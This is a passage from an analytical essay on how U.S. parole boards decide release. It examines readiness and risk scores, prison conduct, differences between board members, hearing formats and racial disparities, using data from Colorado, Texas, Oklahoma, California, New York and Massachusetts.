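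Defenders of victims' input can reply that luck affects every decision that depends on evidence. A burglar may go free because the only witness moved away, but that is no reason for courts to stop hearing witnesses. This reply works when the victim has information about danger, but not for punishment, because a murder is no less serious when the victim had no family. The objection about luck hardly applies to conditions of release, which are supposed to depend on whether there is someone to protect.

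Karteron suggests that ending victims' participation in release hearings may be justified. That would remove most of the luck, but boards would also stop hearing about threats that only the victim knows of. A narrower change would have members ask victims about recent contact and threats before deciding on release, and hear everything else, including the victims' wishes, when setting the conditions. Victims' groups would probably resist, since many victims attend to oppose release. Victims also seek influence outside individual hearings. In July 2026 a coalition of victims' families, prosecutors and advocates sued over new California parole rules that they say could let some of the state's most violent offenders seek release, according to CBS News' *Crime victims, prosecutors sue over California regulations* (2026).

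## Do completed programs and good conduct earn release?

In Colorado, prisoners who have prepared for release are much more likely to get it. The state's guideline rates readiness separately from risk, and covers programs, treatment and the parole plan. Ford's counts for the year to June 2023 give the share of prisoners whom members released at each combination of the two ratings:

| Risk level | Low readiness | Medium readiness | High readiness |
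|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 26.0% | 52.2% | 81.5% |
| Low | 4.0% | 38.5% | 76.1% |
| Medium | 6.1% | 32.9% | 64.6% |
| High | 4.1% | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Very high | 2.4% | 14.7% | 38.3% |
| All | 10.4% | 35.1% | 71.8% |

A very high-risk prisoner with high readiness had a better chance of release (38.3%) than a very low-risk prisoner with low readiness (26.0%), although the guideline recommends refusing the first and releasing the second.

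Some of this pattern is circular, because the member supplies three of the five readiness ratings, which can be enough to move a prisoner from low readiness to high. A member who decided on the crime alone and then chose ratings to match would produce a similar table. But members probably don't do that very often, because they sometimes recorded ratings that didn't match their decisions. They released 114 very low-risk people whose readiness was low and refused 75 whose readiness was high.

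Readiness also overlaps with risk. The two questionnaire items come from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which some boards use to assess risk. Its 54 questions cover criminal history as well as work, drug use and attitudes. Prisoners with long records may therefore lose readiness points that they cannot regain by completing programs, and some of the apparent reward for preparation may be a further penalty for their criminal record.

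### Readiness and risk in the pandemic

COVID-19 put the board under pressure to release more people, which gave researchers a chance to see which standard it would relax. Gaes and Laskorunsky (2023), in *Balancing Risk*, a study for the Robina Institute, compared about 17,800 Colorado decisions from January 2018 to February 2020 with about 6,800 from the rest of 2020. They estimated how much the chance of release fell when a prisoner's risk or readiness was worse by one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between prisoners:

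| | Before the pandemic | March to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse risk score | 5.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Worse readiness score | 16.2 points | 16.0 points |

During the pandemic, the board gave risk slightly less weight than before and readiness almost as much weight as before. Gaes and Laskorunsky describe readiness as about three times as influential as risk in both periods, but the ratio calculated from their figures is 2.7 before the pandemic and 4 during it.

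The researchers think members are less flexible about readiness because a prisoner with no approved home has nowhere to go, and one with serious mental health needs may be in danger without care outside. They conclude that improving readiness is a better way to raise release rates than reducing risk. That may be true, but the members' own ratings make up much of the readiness score, so if more prisoners learned a trade such as welding, members might come to expect more. The regression also left out the crime and everything else the board considers. Together, the two scores predicted decisions only modestly better than the overall grant rate would have.

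The study puts the average chance of release at 43% before the pandemic and 57% after it began, for people with the same scores. The second figure looks like a misprint, because the printed chances of release and refusal add up to 95% for the first period and 105% for the second. Swapping two of the four numbers makes both pairs add up to 100% and changes the 57% to 53%.

The board also made more use of a "fast-track" power to release low-risk, well-prepared prisoners without a hearing. It had used this power only 14 times in a year with more than 9,000 application hearings, but 431 people left prison that way between March and December 2020. They got out an average of 13 days earlier than similar prisoners released the ordinary way, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gaes and Laskorunsky explain the small difference by saying that these people would have gone home soon anyway.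 Seriously ill prisoners released under a separate program, who often had long sentences, got out 212 days earlier.

### Does a clean record help as much as a violation hurts?

Researchers in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and an unnamed Midwestern state all found that conduct in prison helped to predict parole decisions. Young, Mukamal and Favre-Bulle, who studied 754 hearings in California, cite a review of earlier studies in which conduct and the severity of the crime were the main influences. In their own hearings, prisoners also benefited from age, which they had not earned. After controlling for conduct, programs and other factors, the researchers found that being ten years older made a prisoner between 1.3 and 5 times as likely to get parole. The same good record was also more likely to lead to parole in some years than in others, since the California board granted parole in 8% of hearings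 in 2008 and 30% in 2015.

Under Colorado's guideline, a serious violation raises a prisoner's risk score far more than a clean record lowers it. A prisoner in the low band of the risk scale starts with 2 points. If he has no recent violations, he ends with 1.25, which is very low risk, and the guideline recommends release regardless of his readiness. If he committed one violation of the most serious class eleven months ago, it adds 4 points and he ends with more than 5. That is very high risk, and the guideline recommends refusing release even if he is ready. Two months later the violation is more than a year old, and his score returns to 1.25 if nothing else has changed.

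The reward for good conduct also stops growing. Twenty clean years earn the same 0.75 points as one.

It can make sense for a board member to worry a lot about a serious violation but give little credit for not having one, because a rare event carries more information than its absence. Only 2.4% of the people leaving Colorado's prisons between March and December 2020 had committed a serious violation in the previous year. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend, and that 5% of those 300 have a serious violation, compared with 1% of the other 700. Then 22 prisoners will have a serious violation, and 68% of them will reoffend. Among the 978 without one, 29% will reoffend, barely below the 30% for the whole group.

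Minor violations are different because they are common. Wang cites a 2016 federal survey in which over half of people in state prisons said staff had written them up in the past year. If 30% of people reoffend, and 60% of them and 50% of everyone else get a write-up, the reoffending rate is 34% for those with a write-up and 26% for those without. A clean year should then count in someone's favor about as much as a write-up counts against them.

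Wang says that boards don't treat them evenly, and that members can use a single write-up to discredit an otherwise good record. She gives the example of the Menendez brothers, whom California commissioners denied parole in 2025, partly because they had used forbidden cell phones. She doesn't measure how often this happens. She also leaves out a reason for members to take even minor violations seriously, which is that someone who ignores prison rules may ignore parole rules too. But a strict guard will write up more people than a lenient one, so the difference between two records may partly reflect how strict the guards were.

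A violation can also set a prisoner back before his hearing. Colorado prisoners can reach their eligibility date sooner by earning credits for taking part in programs, and in many prisons a prisoner can lose such credits for a violation. He can also be put in solitary confinement, which takes him out of his classes. The board may then see a violation, a later hearing and an unfinished program in his file, all from one incident.

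### Programs that prisoners can't get

Preparation doesn't help much when a board refuses people because of their crimes. Heller and colleagues say that many people in New York get no concrete advice on how to prepare, and that the board tells them to come back in a year or two, then refuses them again for the same reason. Even a board that does care about programs can ask for one the prisoner can't take, because the prison system, not the board, runs the programs and chooses who gets a place.

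Wang describes boards granting parole on condition that the prisoner finishes a particular program, even if it has a long waiting list or his prison doesn't offer it. If a prison gives places first to the people closest to release, a man the board refused because he hadn't taken the course goes to the back of the line, since he has no release date in sight. The board may then refuse him again for the same reason. Prisoners can also lose a place because of a transfer or an illness, and board members may see only that they didn't finish.

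States have tried at least three remedies:

- **Nebraska** forbids its board to refuse parole solely because the prison delayed a program or didn't offer it.
- **West Virginia** has since September 2021 let the board release people who couldn't finish a required program, as long as they can take it outside. The board can drop the requirement if it would be an undue burden.
- **Colorado** gives prisoners on a waiting list the same readiness points as those who did well in the program.

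The word "solely" makes Nebraska's rule easy to get around. A board that wants to refuse someone who is still waiting for drug treatment can add that his parole plan is weak. West Virginia's rule is more useful to prisoners because it gives the board an alternative to refusing. But it depends on treatment being available outside prison, which may be a problem in rural areas.

Colorado's rule protects the prisoner's score, but members can still refuse release. They refused 446 people with low or very low risk and medium or high readiness, and in 234 of those cases (52.5%) they mentioned concerns about treatment or needs such as drug use. Ford's categories don't separate prisoners who turned down treatment from those still waiting for it. Gaes and Laskorunsky think that when someone is partway through a program, members tend to approve a delayed release. That's better for the prisoner than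 waiting a year for another hearing, but he still can't leave until the prison has taught the course.

Wang argues that people who are otherwise ready for release should go home and take the program there. This is convincing for a job-skills class, but less so for a man who commits robberies when he is using drugs, since he may commit another before a treatment place opens outside. The board could require him to attend treatment, but it could send him back to prison only after he had stopped going.

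Some states promise release more directly. According to Gaes and Laskorunsky, twelve have a form of administrative parole, under which prisoners who meet set treatment and program goals go home without a case-by-case board decision. This gives prisoners a clear target and spares board members the blame if a release goes wrong. It also makes a missing program a bigger problem for prisoners, because there may be no board member to make an exception.

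### Does the board count the same thing twice?

One violation of prison rules can count against a prisoner three times. Colorado's risk scale includes such violations, so a violation may raise his score. The guideline then adds points if the violation is recent. A member can still reject advice to release him and cite the violation as a reason, as members often did when they refused low-risk prisoners.

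There is some evidence that conduct in prison affects how long people stay there. In Gaes and Laskorunsky's analysis of about 6,300 people who left Colorado prisons between March and December 2020, each extra point on the risk score was associated with 47 more days in prison after the parole eligibility date. A recent minor violation adds 2 points, or about 94 days, but people with one stayed another 103 days beyond what their risk scores accounted for. A serious violation adds 4 points, or about 187 days, with no clear delay beyond that.

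The score already counts both minor and serious violations, so members may be counting the minor ones twice. Gaes and Laskorunsky used misconduct only as a control and didn't interpret these results. The extra 103 days could also come from something else about prisoners who break minor rules, such as being angry at their hearings.

Counting a violation again would improve the forecast if the risk scale gave it too little weight. For Colorado's guideline to be right, that weight would have to be far too small. The guideline can move someone from the low band, where 28.1% of people reoffended, to the same level as the very high band, where 77.8% did. For that to be accurate, a serious violation would have to be about nine times as common among the low-band prisoners who go on to reoffend as among those who don't. It would also have to add that much to what the scale already knew. (The guideline's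 levels don't correspond exactly to the bands, so this is only a rough check.)

But the guideline is only partly a forecast, and boards have other reasons to penalize violations. Prisons are safer if prisoners believe that misconduct will delay their release. A member who denies release for that reason is using parole to keep order, and shouldn't describe the prisoner as more dangerous than he is.

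Programs are less likely to be counted twice, because Colorado's risk scale has no item for completing them. A member could therefore learn something new from a completed program, even if the program does not reduce reoffending. Suppose 50 of 100 prisoners with the same score volunteer for a course that has no effect. If 20% of the volunteers and 40% of the others reoffend, finishing the course is a useful sign, since it identifies the people who wanted to change. But if the board requires the course and all 100 finish it, 30% of them will reoffend, and the board learns nothing from the certificate. The board learns less from a program it requires, so requiring one makes sense only if the program itself reduces reoffending.

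The pandemic could have provided a test, because the board gave risk scores less weight but still insisted on readiness. Gaes and Laskorunsky planned to compare reoffending by people released early because of the pandemic with reoffending by similar people released in the usual way. They dropped the plan after Colorado officials convinced them that nobody could measure reoffending reliably during that period.

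## Does the outcome depend on who decides and how the hearing is held?

In the 2025 fiscal year, the chair of the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles voted for release in 74% of her cases. The state's 23 other voters, a mix of board members and parole commissioners, did so in 36% to 46% of theirs. Most of the chair's cases are "extraordinary" ones, which need a two-thirds vote of the full board. She votes last, and voting stops after three refusals, so her colleagues have already approved most of the cases that reach her. Her higher rate therefore doesn't mean that she is more lenient than they are.

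Different grant rates show that two members decide differently only if they get similar cases. The other Texas voters get different cases because they work from seven offices, each near a different group of prisons, and the Gatesville office handles more women than the others. Anthony Ramirez in San Antonio had the lowest approval rate, 36.5%, and Richard Aiello in Austin had the highest after the chair, 45.8%. But Aiello had more cases at the favorable guideline levels. If both men had approved cases at the statewide rate for each level, Ramirez would have approved 39.0% and Aiello 42.9%. The mix of levels therefore explains about four of the nine percentage points between them. The other five may come from how the two men decide, or from differences between prisoners that the guideline doesn't account for.

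Two voters can also have the same overall rate and still decide differently. Troy Fox and Mary Farley, whom the board lists under its Austin office, each approved 41.6% of their cases:

| Guideline level | Fox | Farley |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 32% |
| 3 | 25% | 28% |
| 4 | 31% | 38% |
| 5 | 38% | 39% |
| 6 | 57% | 47% |
| 7 (most favorable) | 80% | 76% |

Farley was more likely than Fox to vote for parole for a prisoner at level 4, but less likely at level 6. Each voted on more than 1,400 cases at level 6, so the gap there is far too large to be due to chance. Fox's votes followed the guideline more closely, but their overall rates of voting for parole don't show this.

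Even this comparison has a weakness. The Texas voters cast about 147,000 votes on 68,694 cases, or 2.1 per case, so a third panel member probably votes only when the first two disagree. A member who often votes third will get many borderline cases, so their approval rate will vary less from level to level, as Farley's does.

### Votes on the same cases

Oklahoma allows a cleaner comparison, because all five members of its board vote on the same prisoners. People convicted of violent crimes go through two stages. At Stage I, members vote on whether to move the case to a fuller hearing. At Stage II, they vote on whether to recommend parole to the governor.

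The Oklahoma Pardon and Parole Board publishes each member's votes. In the year to June 2024, it considered 1,409 violent cases at Stage I. Richard Miller voted yes on 173 of them and Edward Konieczny on 254, almost 50% more. Apart from a few cases in which one of them stepped aside, they voted on the same people, so the gap must come from differences between the two members.

The published percentages are less reliable than the votes themselves, because the board includes the cases a member missed when it calculates that member's rate of yes votes. Calvin Prince's published rate is 17.6%, just below Konieczny's 18.0%. But Prince missed all of July 2023, when there were 95 of these cases. Without them, his rate is 18.9%, the highest of the three members who served all year.

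Members differed even more over requests to shorten a sentence. Of 358 such requests at the first stage, Miller supported 23 and Prince supported 110.

The gaps between members' votes also change from month to month, so a single month's figures could make members look far apart or close together. In May 2025, according to the Oklahoma Pardon and Parole Board, Miller voted yes on 17 of 128 violent Stage I cases, and Kevin Buchanan, the chairman, voted yes on 41. In June, Buchanan voted yes on 33 of 116 such cases, and two of his colleagues voted yes on 26 each.

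These disagreements matter a lot when a member is away. Oklahoma requires three yes votes however many members are present. Ross (2026) reported in *Oklahoma parole rates drop when board member is absent* that the board advanced 8.8% of prisoners from the Stage I docket in April 2025, when Buchanan was absent, compared with 17.5% over the whole year.

An absence does not affect prisoners' chances if the members always vote the same way, but it lowers them a lot if members often disagree. If each member voted yes on 20% of cases, independently of the others, a full board would advance 5.8% of prisoners and a board of four only 2.7%. Real members must agree much more often than this, because the board advanced 17.5%. But April's drop suggests that many cases depend on one or two votes.

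April's applicants don't seem to have been weaker than May's. Susan Stava voted yes on 23.5% of the violent cases in April and 22.7% in May, and Sean Malloy on 12.2% and 14.1%. Buchanan's absence probably mattered more, because he voted yes more often than most of his colleagues that spring. If Miller had been absent instead, prisoners would probably have lost fewer votes.

Kyle Counts, the board's executive director, acknowledged the disadvantage to Ross but said the state constitution prevents the agency from fixing it. The 1944 measure that created the board doesn't mention alternates or compulsory attendance. A bill to add alternates and penalize absences passed the state House but stalled in the Senate. Even without a change in the law, the board might be able to postpone cases that fall one vote short until all five members are present.

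### California's commissioners

In most places, members don't vote on the same cases, so researchers have to adjust for differences between the cases. The largest attempt is Hong's Project Recon, which covers 34,993 California hearings with known outcomes from 2007 to 2019.

Hong's regression includes the presiding commissioner's past grant rate at the time of each hearing. A strict commissioner, at the 10th percentile, had granted parole in 4.8% of earlier hearings, and a lenient one, at the 90th percentile, in 34.4%. After controlling for the crime, the psychologist's risk rating, conduct in prison and other factors, she found that a prisoner's odds of parole were 2.8 times as high with the lenient commissioner. A prisoner with a 10% chance before the strict commissioner would have about a 24% chance before the lenient one.

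An odds ratio of 2.8 is a big difference, though much smaller than the raw odds ratio of about 10.5. Much of the raw gap therefore came from differences in the cases, prisons and years in which the commissioners worked. Hong compares the 2.8 with a raw ratio of 7.2, but that is a ratio of grant rates, not odds.

The board's grant rate rose a lot over this period, so a commissioner's low past rate may only reflect having served early on. Hong checked this by repeating the analysis on the 17,287 hearings held from 2014 onward. In those hearings, an extra ten percentage points on the commissioner's past grant rate raised the odds of parole by 34%, compared with 41% in the full data.

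The psychologist's rating mattered more than the commissioner. The odds of parole were 4.4 times lower for prisoners rated "moderate" than for those rated "low", and 19.4 times lower for those rated "high". Each extra year without a violation raised the odds by only about 2%, so a prisoner would need decades of good behavior to make up for having the strict commissioner instead of the lenient one.

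Hong also ran a test that doesn't depend on measuring every difference between prisoners. California doesn't assign commissioners to hearings by lottery, but within one prison and year, which commissioner a prisoner gets may depend on little more than whether the hearing falls in May or June. Hong assumed this was as good as random. She shuffled the hearings among commissioners by computer 10,000 times, within each prison and year, and recorded the grant rate each commissioner would have had in each shuffle.

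She did this for the 52 commissioners who had held at least 50 hearings, and worked out the range that covered 99.9% of the shuffles for each one. If commissioners were interchangeable, there would be only about a 5% chance of even one real grant rate falling outside its range. Fourteen commissioners had rates outside their ranges, some because they were stricter and others because they were more lenient.

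The count of 14 commissioners is probably too low. A few unusual cases can greatly change the rate of a commissioner with 60 hearings, so the test allows a wide range and only an extreme rate would stand out. The other 38 may also differ from one another, but by too little for this test to detect. The count could instead be too high if prisons send their hardest cases to particular commissioners. Hong assumes they don't, which she calls plausible but can't prove.

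Comparing hearings within a single year also removes most of the effect of new laws and new governors. This helps because governors appoint the commissioners, but it also means the test can't show whether one governor's appointees are stricter than another's. The analysis covers only the presiding commissioner, while a typical panel has one of the 21 commissioners and a deputy commissioner from the civil service, as an official explained at a legislative hearing transcribed by CalMatters. The deputy could soften or reinforce a strict commissioner's decisions.

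### The prisoner's lawyer

Prisoners in California can hire a lawyer or accept one the board appoints. About a fifth hire one, and after controlling for the case, Hong found that this roughly doubled their odds of parole. Hired lawyers spoke almost twice as many words as appointed ones. Clients of hired lawyers also spoke about 25% more, and their hearings were 18% longer.

Lawyers may not explain all of the better results. The odds of hiring a lawyer were about twice as high for prisoners who had a job offer waiting. These prisoners may also have had more help from their families, such as a home to go to or someone to practice with, and Hong's data don't cover all of that. Some prisoners may also pay for a lawyer only when they think they have a good chance.

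California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2023), which advises the state legislature, is concerned that two otherwise identical prisoners might get different results because only one could get a private attorney. It says the state has tried to improve appointed lawyers and hearing preparation, but there isn't enough data to know whether this has worked.

### An interview, a file or the full board

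Colorado's board uses regular hearings, file reviews and full-board reviews, and its figures show how hard the three formats are to compare. File reviews and full-board reviews involve no interview, and at least four members have to agree in a full-board review.

According to Ford, when the guideline advised release in the year to June 2023, members followed it 59.4% of the time in file reviews, compared with 52.5% across all regular hearings. This doesn't necessarily mean that members trust the guideline more when they don't meet the prisoner.

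But most people who got file reviews were at very low risk, so they differed from other applicants. Their low risk alone doesn't explain the higher release rate, since members released about 53% of very low-risk people in regular hearings. Readiness could explain it, because members released 26% of very low-risk people with low readiness and 82% of those with high readiness. If the people who got file reviews were slightly more ready, that would be enough to produce a seven-point gap.

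The 59.4% also leaves out cases in which members switched off the guideline with the bypass button. The board was supposed to stop using the button for file reviews in August 2019, but members used it in 86 of the 741 file reviews in 2022–23 for people the guideline covers. They refused parole in at least 72 of those 86. If the guideline would have favored many of these people, members followed its advice in file reviews less often than the published figure suggests.

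The full board released 67.8% of the people it reviewed, about twice the rate for regular hearings. In most of these cases, a single member had already considered the prisoner and referred the case upward. A member who is sure that a prisoner should stay in prison can refuse parole, so the referred prisoners are probably better candidates than average, and the higher rate doesn't show that groups are more lenient than individuals. The pattern is similar in Oklahoma, where Konieczny voted yes on 18% of violent cases at Stage I and 85% of the cases at Stage II, after the board had removed most of the weaker ones.

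These referrals also affect how strict Colorado's board looks. The 33% grant rate for regular hearings leaves out everyone a member referred. If the full board's 67.8% grant rate applies to the 1,368 people it reviewed who were covered by the guideline, the combined grant rate for both formats was about 43%.

### How much time does a case get?

A hearing for someone serving life in California typically lasts two to three hours, according to *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*. The state held over 6,000 hearings in 2024. If its 21 commissioners had shared them equally, each would have presided over about 290, or a little more than one per working day.

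In Texas, parole board members never meet the applicant at a hearing. One member in Huntsville voted on 9,327 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and several of her colleagues voted on more than 8,000 each. If she worked 250 eight-hour days with no breaks or other duties, she voted on about 37 cases a day and had about 13 minutes for each. The actual time per case must be shorter, because board members have other work.

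California's parole commissioners spend much more time on each case than Texas's board members do, which makes sense because they decide about people who may spend the rest of their lives in prison. But many Texas prisoners also have long sentences, and a refusal there can mean years of waiting.

Interviews in some states are hardly longer than a Texas file review. The woman from Missouri, for example, couldn't remember whether her hearing had lasted nine minutes or eleven. At a normal speaking speed of about 150 words a minute, a prisoner who spoke for half of a ten-minute hearing would say about 750 words. California prisoners with appointed lawyers speak about 5,400 words on average.

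### What can a board learn in ten minutes?

A short interview is most useful for checking facts. A file can be months old by the time a member reads it. The prisoner can say that he finished his drug program last week, that the sister he planned to live with has moved, or that the assault on his record belongs to another man with the same name. The member can then check these claims, which someone reading only the file would not know about.

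An interview can also show whether the prisoner has thought about practical problems. A member might ask a man who used to drink every night what he will do on his first Friday out. If he names a meeting, a bus route and a friend who has agreed to go with him, the member learns more than from the note "has parole plan" in his file. The member can also follow up on a vague answer, which isn't possible with a letter.

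Ten minutes is much less useful for judging whether the prisoner is sorry or has changed. The research on remorse suggests that members would be bad at this even with more time. In a short hearing, they can form a strong impression of the prisoner but have little chance to test it. A nervous man who gives a bad first answer may have no time to recover. A board that has only ten minutes per person might do better to ask questions whose answers it can check.

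Video hearings give members most of the same information as hearings in person, since a prisoner can correct a mistake in his file just as well on a screen. Video may do more harm to the impression he makes, because a delay on the line can sound like hesitation and he can't make eye contact by looking at a member on the screen. But members who can join from home may miss fewer hearings, which would help prisoners in a state like Oklahoma.

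To find out whether video hearings change decisions, researchers would need a board that used video for some prisoners and not for others, for reasons unrelated to their cases. Comparing grant rates before and after a board switched to video during the pandemic wouldn't be enough. Colorado's board, for example, was under pressure to release more people at the same time, so its grant rate would probably have risen even if every hearing had stayed in person.

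### Does a hurried member rely on the score or on the crime?

Members with little time will probably rely on whatever is quickest to read, such as the risk score, which is a single number or band. They may accept the score because they don't have time to look for reasons to depart from it. A recommendation to release or refuse is even easier to follow, and in states like Colorado, members have to write an explanation only if they depart from it.

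But the crime is quick to read too. "Murder, 1994" takes no longer to understand than "low risk", and it's much more vivid. It takes longer to read the material that could make the crime matter less, such as 20 years of program records, letters from staff and a plan for where to live. A hurried member who skips this material will see only a terrible crime and a low risk score. Refusing is also the safer choice for a member who isn't sure.

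Time pressure could therefore move members' decisions toward the risk score or away from it, depending on what they would have done with a strong file and more time. Suppose a member with an hour would release 60 of 100 low-risk prisoners convicted of violent crimes, 20 of them only because of something near the end of the file. With ten minutes, the member would miss it and release 40, so the decisions would follow the score less closely. If the same member would find a reason in an hour to refuse 30 of 100 low-risk prisoners convicted of theft, a shorter review may lead to more releases, and those decisions would follow the score more closely.

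Deciding from the file, without meeting the applicant, doesn't by itself make a board follow the risk score. Texas and Alabama both decide this way. Approval rates rise steadily with the guideline level in Texas, but risk made little difference to approval in Alabama in 2020.

A better test would compare the same member's decisions on busy days and quiet days. If a board scheduled cases without regard to how strong they were, any change in how closely the member followed the score would have to come from the workload. Boards already have most of the data, since they know how many cases each member decided each day and each prisoner's score.

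## Are prisoners of different races with the same score treated alike?

Most boards don't publish enough data to answer this. Of the boards Wang found that publish more than totals, only those in New York and Massachusetts report grant rates by race, and none reports decisions by race and score together. Researchers therefore have to start with the raw gap in grant rates between races and work out how much of it other factors explain.

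### The raw gap in two states

New York's gap is large, and it has grown. NYU Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied* (2025) gives these release rates:

| Period | People of color | White people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2021 | 33% | 40% | 7 points |
| 2022 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 2023 | 34% | 48% | 14 points |
| 2024 | 35% | 49% | 14 points |
| January to March 2025 | 34% | 48% | 14 points |

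The gap grew because the board has released 46% of white applicants since the start of 2022, up from 40%, while the rate for people of color stayed at 33%. The center says people of color have been 32% less likely to get parole since 2022, but it divided the gap by the average of the two rates. Dividing by the white rate, as most readers would expect, gives 28%. If the board had released people of color at the white rate, it would have released about 1,800 more of them over those 39 months.

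In 2022 the Vera Institute of Justice found release rates of 29% for Black applicants, 31% for Latino applicants and 40% for white ones. Some of this gap may come from how the rates are calculated. According to the institute's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates*, it divides releases by all scheduled interviews, including postponed ones. If one group's interviews are postponed more often, its release rate will be lower even if the board doesn't refuse its members more often. Race is also recorded imperfectly, because the prison system encourages Latino people to choose another racial category as well or instead. If some of them are recorded as white and get parole less often than other white applicants, the true gap is wider.

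Massachusetts has a much smaller gap. These figures for 2023 come from Bohra-Mishra and Fallon (2024), in *2023 Annual Report*, which the state's parole board published:

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant rate, hearings in prisons and jails | 62% of 665 | 67% of 1,395 | 69% of 820 |
| Grant rate, life sentences | 62% of 47 | 56% of 57 | 55% of 20 |
| Assessed as high or very high risk | 56% | 58% | 51% |

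We can learn very little from the figures for life sentences, because if the board had granted parole to three fewer Black prisoners, the Black grant rate would have been below the white rate. The five-point gap in the other hearings amounts to about 35 grants, and chance alone would produce a gap that big in about one year in 50.

Risk doesn't explain that gap, because Black applicants were assessed as slightly safer than white ones. The type of institution might explain some of it. The board granted parole to 70% of applicants in county jails and 58% of those in state prisons, where sentences are generally longer. But this would explain the whole gap only if Black applicants were about 43 percentage points more likely than white applicants to come from a state prison.

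Differences in the crimes could also skew comparisons between races. Andy Vargas, a state representative who co-chaired a commission on racism in Massachusetts parole, said the commission couldn't compare outcomes across races for the same offense, according to WHAV's *Vargas Says Parole Commission Lacked Certain Data to Properly Evaluate Possible Racism* (2022). So a small raw gap doesn't show that the board treats similar people alike. If Black applicants had committed less serious crimes on average, equal grant rates would suggest the board was harder on them.

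CommonWealth Beacon's *Parole commission investigating racism hits data roadblock* reports that the commission also had no data on how long people wait to leave after the board approves them. Two groups with the same grant rate could go home months apart if one has more trouble finding approved housing. Prisoners in Massachusetts also waived or postponed almost half of their hearings in 2023. If those who expect to be denied are more likely to do this, a group that waives more hearings will have a higher grant rate without being treated any better.

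### What happens when researchers control for the file?

Studies that compare prisoners with similar files disagree. In a 2008 study of young prisoners in a Midwestern state, Huebner and Bynum found that Black prisoners waited longer for parole than white ones, even after controls for their legal history, personal characteristics and communities. In the same year, Morgan and Smith found no significant effect of race on parole decisions in Alabama.

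The two states' boards may simply differ. But a study can also find no significant effect when there is a real gap. With 300 prisoners of each race and a grant rate of about 35%, a gap would have to be nearly eight percentage points to be statistically significant. New York's gap from 2016 to 2021 was seven points, which would not have been significant in a study of that size, though it affected thousands of people.

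According to Laqueur and Copus, a 2016 *New York Times* analysis found that New York's parole board released fewer than one in six Black and Hispanic men after their first hearing, but one in four white men. The NYU Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied* (2024) says that the *Times* and the *Albany Times Union* each found that Black and Latino applicants were far less likely to get parole, even after controlling for factors such as prior offenses and the seriousness of the crime. Controlling for those two factors alone would not rule out differences in conduct or preparation.

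The most detailed evidence comes from California. *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (Young and Pearlman, 2021) used transcripts of more than 700 hearings for people serving life and found that Black candidates were significantly less likely to get parole. Walker's *Psychological Evaluations and Other Subjective Assessments Contribute to Racial Disparities in Parole* reports that just under half of the gap was associated with professionals' subjective assessments, such as psychological evaluations, prosecutors' recommendations and reports on behavior. The rest could come from the commissioners or from differences between prisoners that the transcripts don't capture.

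Kristen Bell, one of the researchers who sued for California's race data, read 465 parole hearing transcripts from the first 18 months of a 2014 law on people imprisoned for crimes they committed when young. Prisoners who had recent rule violations and had not taken part in programs were unlikely to get parole whatever their race, as WitnessLA reports. But she found disparities by race and wealth among prisoners who showed signs of rehabilitation.

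Studies that average over all prisoners can understate a racial gap that exists mainly among those with strong records. Suppose half of a board's white applicants and half of its Black applicants have weak records. The board releases 5% of applicants with weak records in both groups, but among those with strong records it releases 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The overall gap is 10 percentage points, but it is 20 points among applicants with strong records, who had a realistic chance of release.

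California's board disputes that race affects its decisions. After the Legislative Analyst's Office raised the possibility in 2023, Jennifer Shaffer, who then ran the board, cited a report by the state's penal code revision body as evidence against it, according to CapRadio. She also argued that because two people have to agree on every decision, "the idea of different biases gets a little muted".

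Requiring two commissioners to agree reduces bias if they argue with each other and one corrects the other. If they vote independently and share the same bias, the requirement makes the bias worse. Suppose each would release 50% of white candidates and 40% of equally suitable Black ones. Both will vote yes for 25% of the white candidates and 16% of the Black ones, so a Black candidate's chance falls from four-fifths of a white candidate's to less than two-thirds. To bring in different perspectives, state law requires the governor's appointees to reflect the state's racial and economic make-up as nearly as possible, as the Legislative Analyst's Office notes, but a two-person panel can't reflect much of that make-up.

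### A gap without prejudice

Two economic studies found no evidence that parole boards are prejudiced against Black prisoners. Mechoulan and Sahuguet used national records, and Anwar and Fang used Pennsylvania's. Both studies looked at how people did after release to test whether boards require a lower risk from Black prisoners than from others.

These results conflict with the California study less than they seem to, because the economists tested only whether boards hold prisoners of different races to the same standard of risk. A board can do that and still release fewer Black prisoners if the evaluations it relies on overstate those prisoners' risk. The outcome tests would correctly find no prejudice by the board, but the prisoners would still be worse off because of their race.

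The tests also assume that the board bases its decisions on risk, but New York's board, for example, often doesn't. They are good evidence that members don't generally set a stricter risk standard for Black prisoners, but weaker evidence that race makes no difference to who gets parole.

### How controlling for a score can hide a disparity

Imagine 100 white and 100 Black prisoners who are equally dangerous. A psychologist rates 60 of the white prisoners as low-risk, but only 40 of the Black ones, and rates everyone else as moderate. The board then releases half of those rated low and a tenth of those rated moderate, paying no attention to race:

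| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low-risk | 60 | 40 |
| Released from this group | 30 | 20 |
| Rated moderate-risk | 40 | 60 |
| Released from this group | 4 | 6 |
| Total released | 34 | 26 |

The totals differ by eight points, but the gap disappears when a researcher controls for the rating, because the board released 50% of the low-risk group and 10% of the moderate-risk group whatever their race. The researcher could correctly report that the board treats prisoners with the same rating alike. But eight Black prisoners are still in prison because the psychologist rated them more harshly, and controlling for the rating hides the effect of that harsher rating.

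Leaving the rating out of the regression doesn't solve the problem. If the white prisoners really were safer, the psychologist was right, and the table would look the same. The eight-point gap would then come from a real difference in risk, and neither the psychologist nor the board would be to blame. Researchers should report the gap both with and without the control. Young and Pearlman's finding about "just under half" lets readers work out both, but neither number shows whether the evaluations were accurate.

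To check that, researchers could compare how often people with the same rating reoffend after release. In the example, suppose that 60 prisoners of each race would reoffend at a rate of 5% and 40 at a rate of 15%, and that the psychologist's only mistake was to rate 20 of the safer Black prisoners as moderate. White prisoners rated moderate would then reoffend at a rate of 15% and Black ones at about 12%. That difference would reveal the bias, but researchers would need about 800 released prisoners of each race from the moderate group for a 50% chance of detecting it. The board releases only a tenth of that group, and those it chooses may not be typical of the rest.

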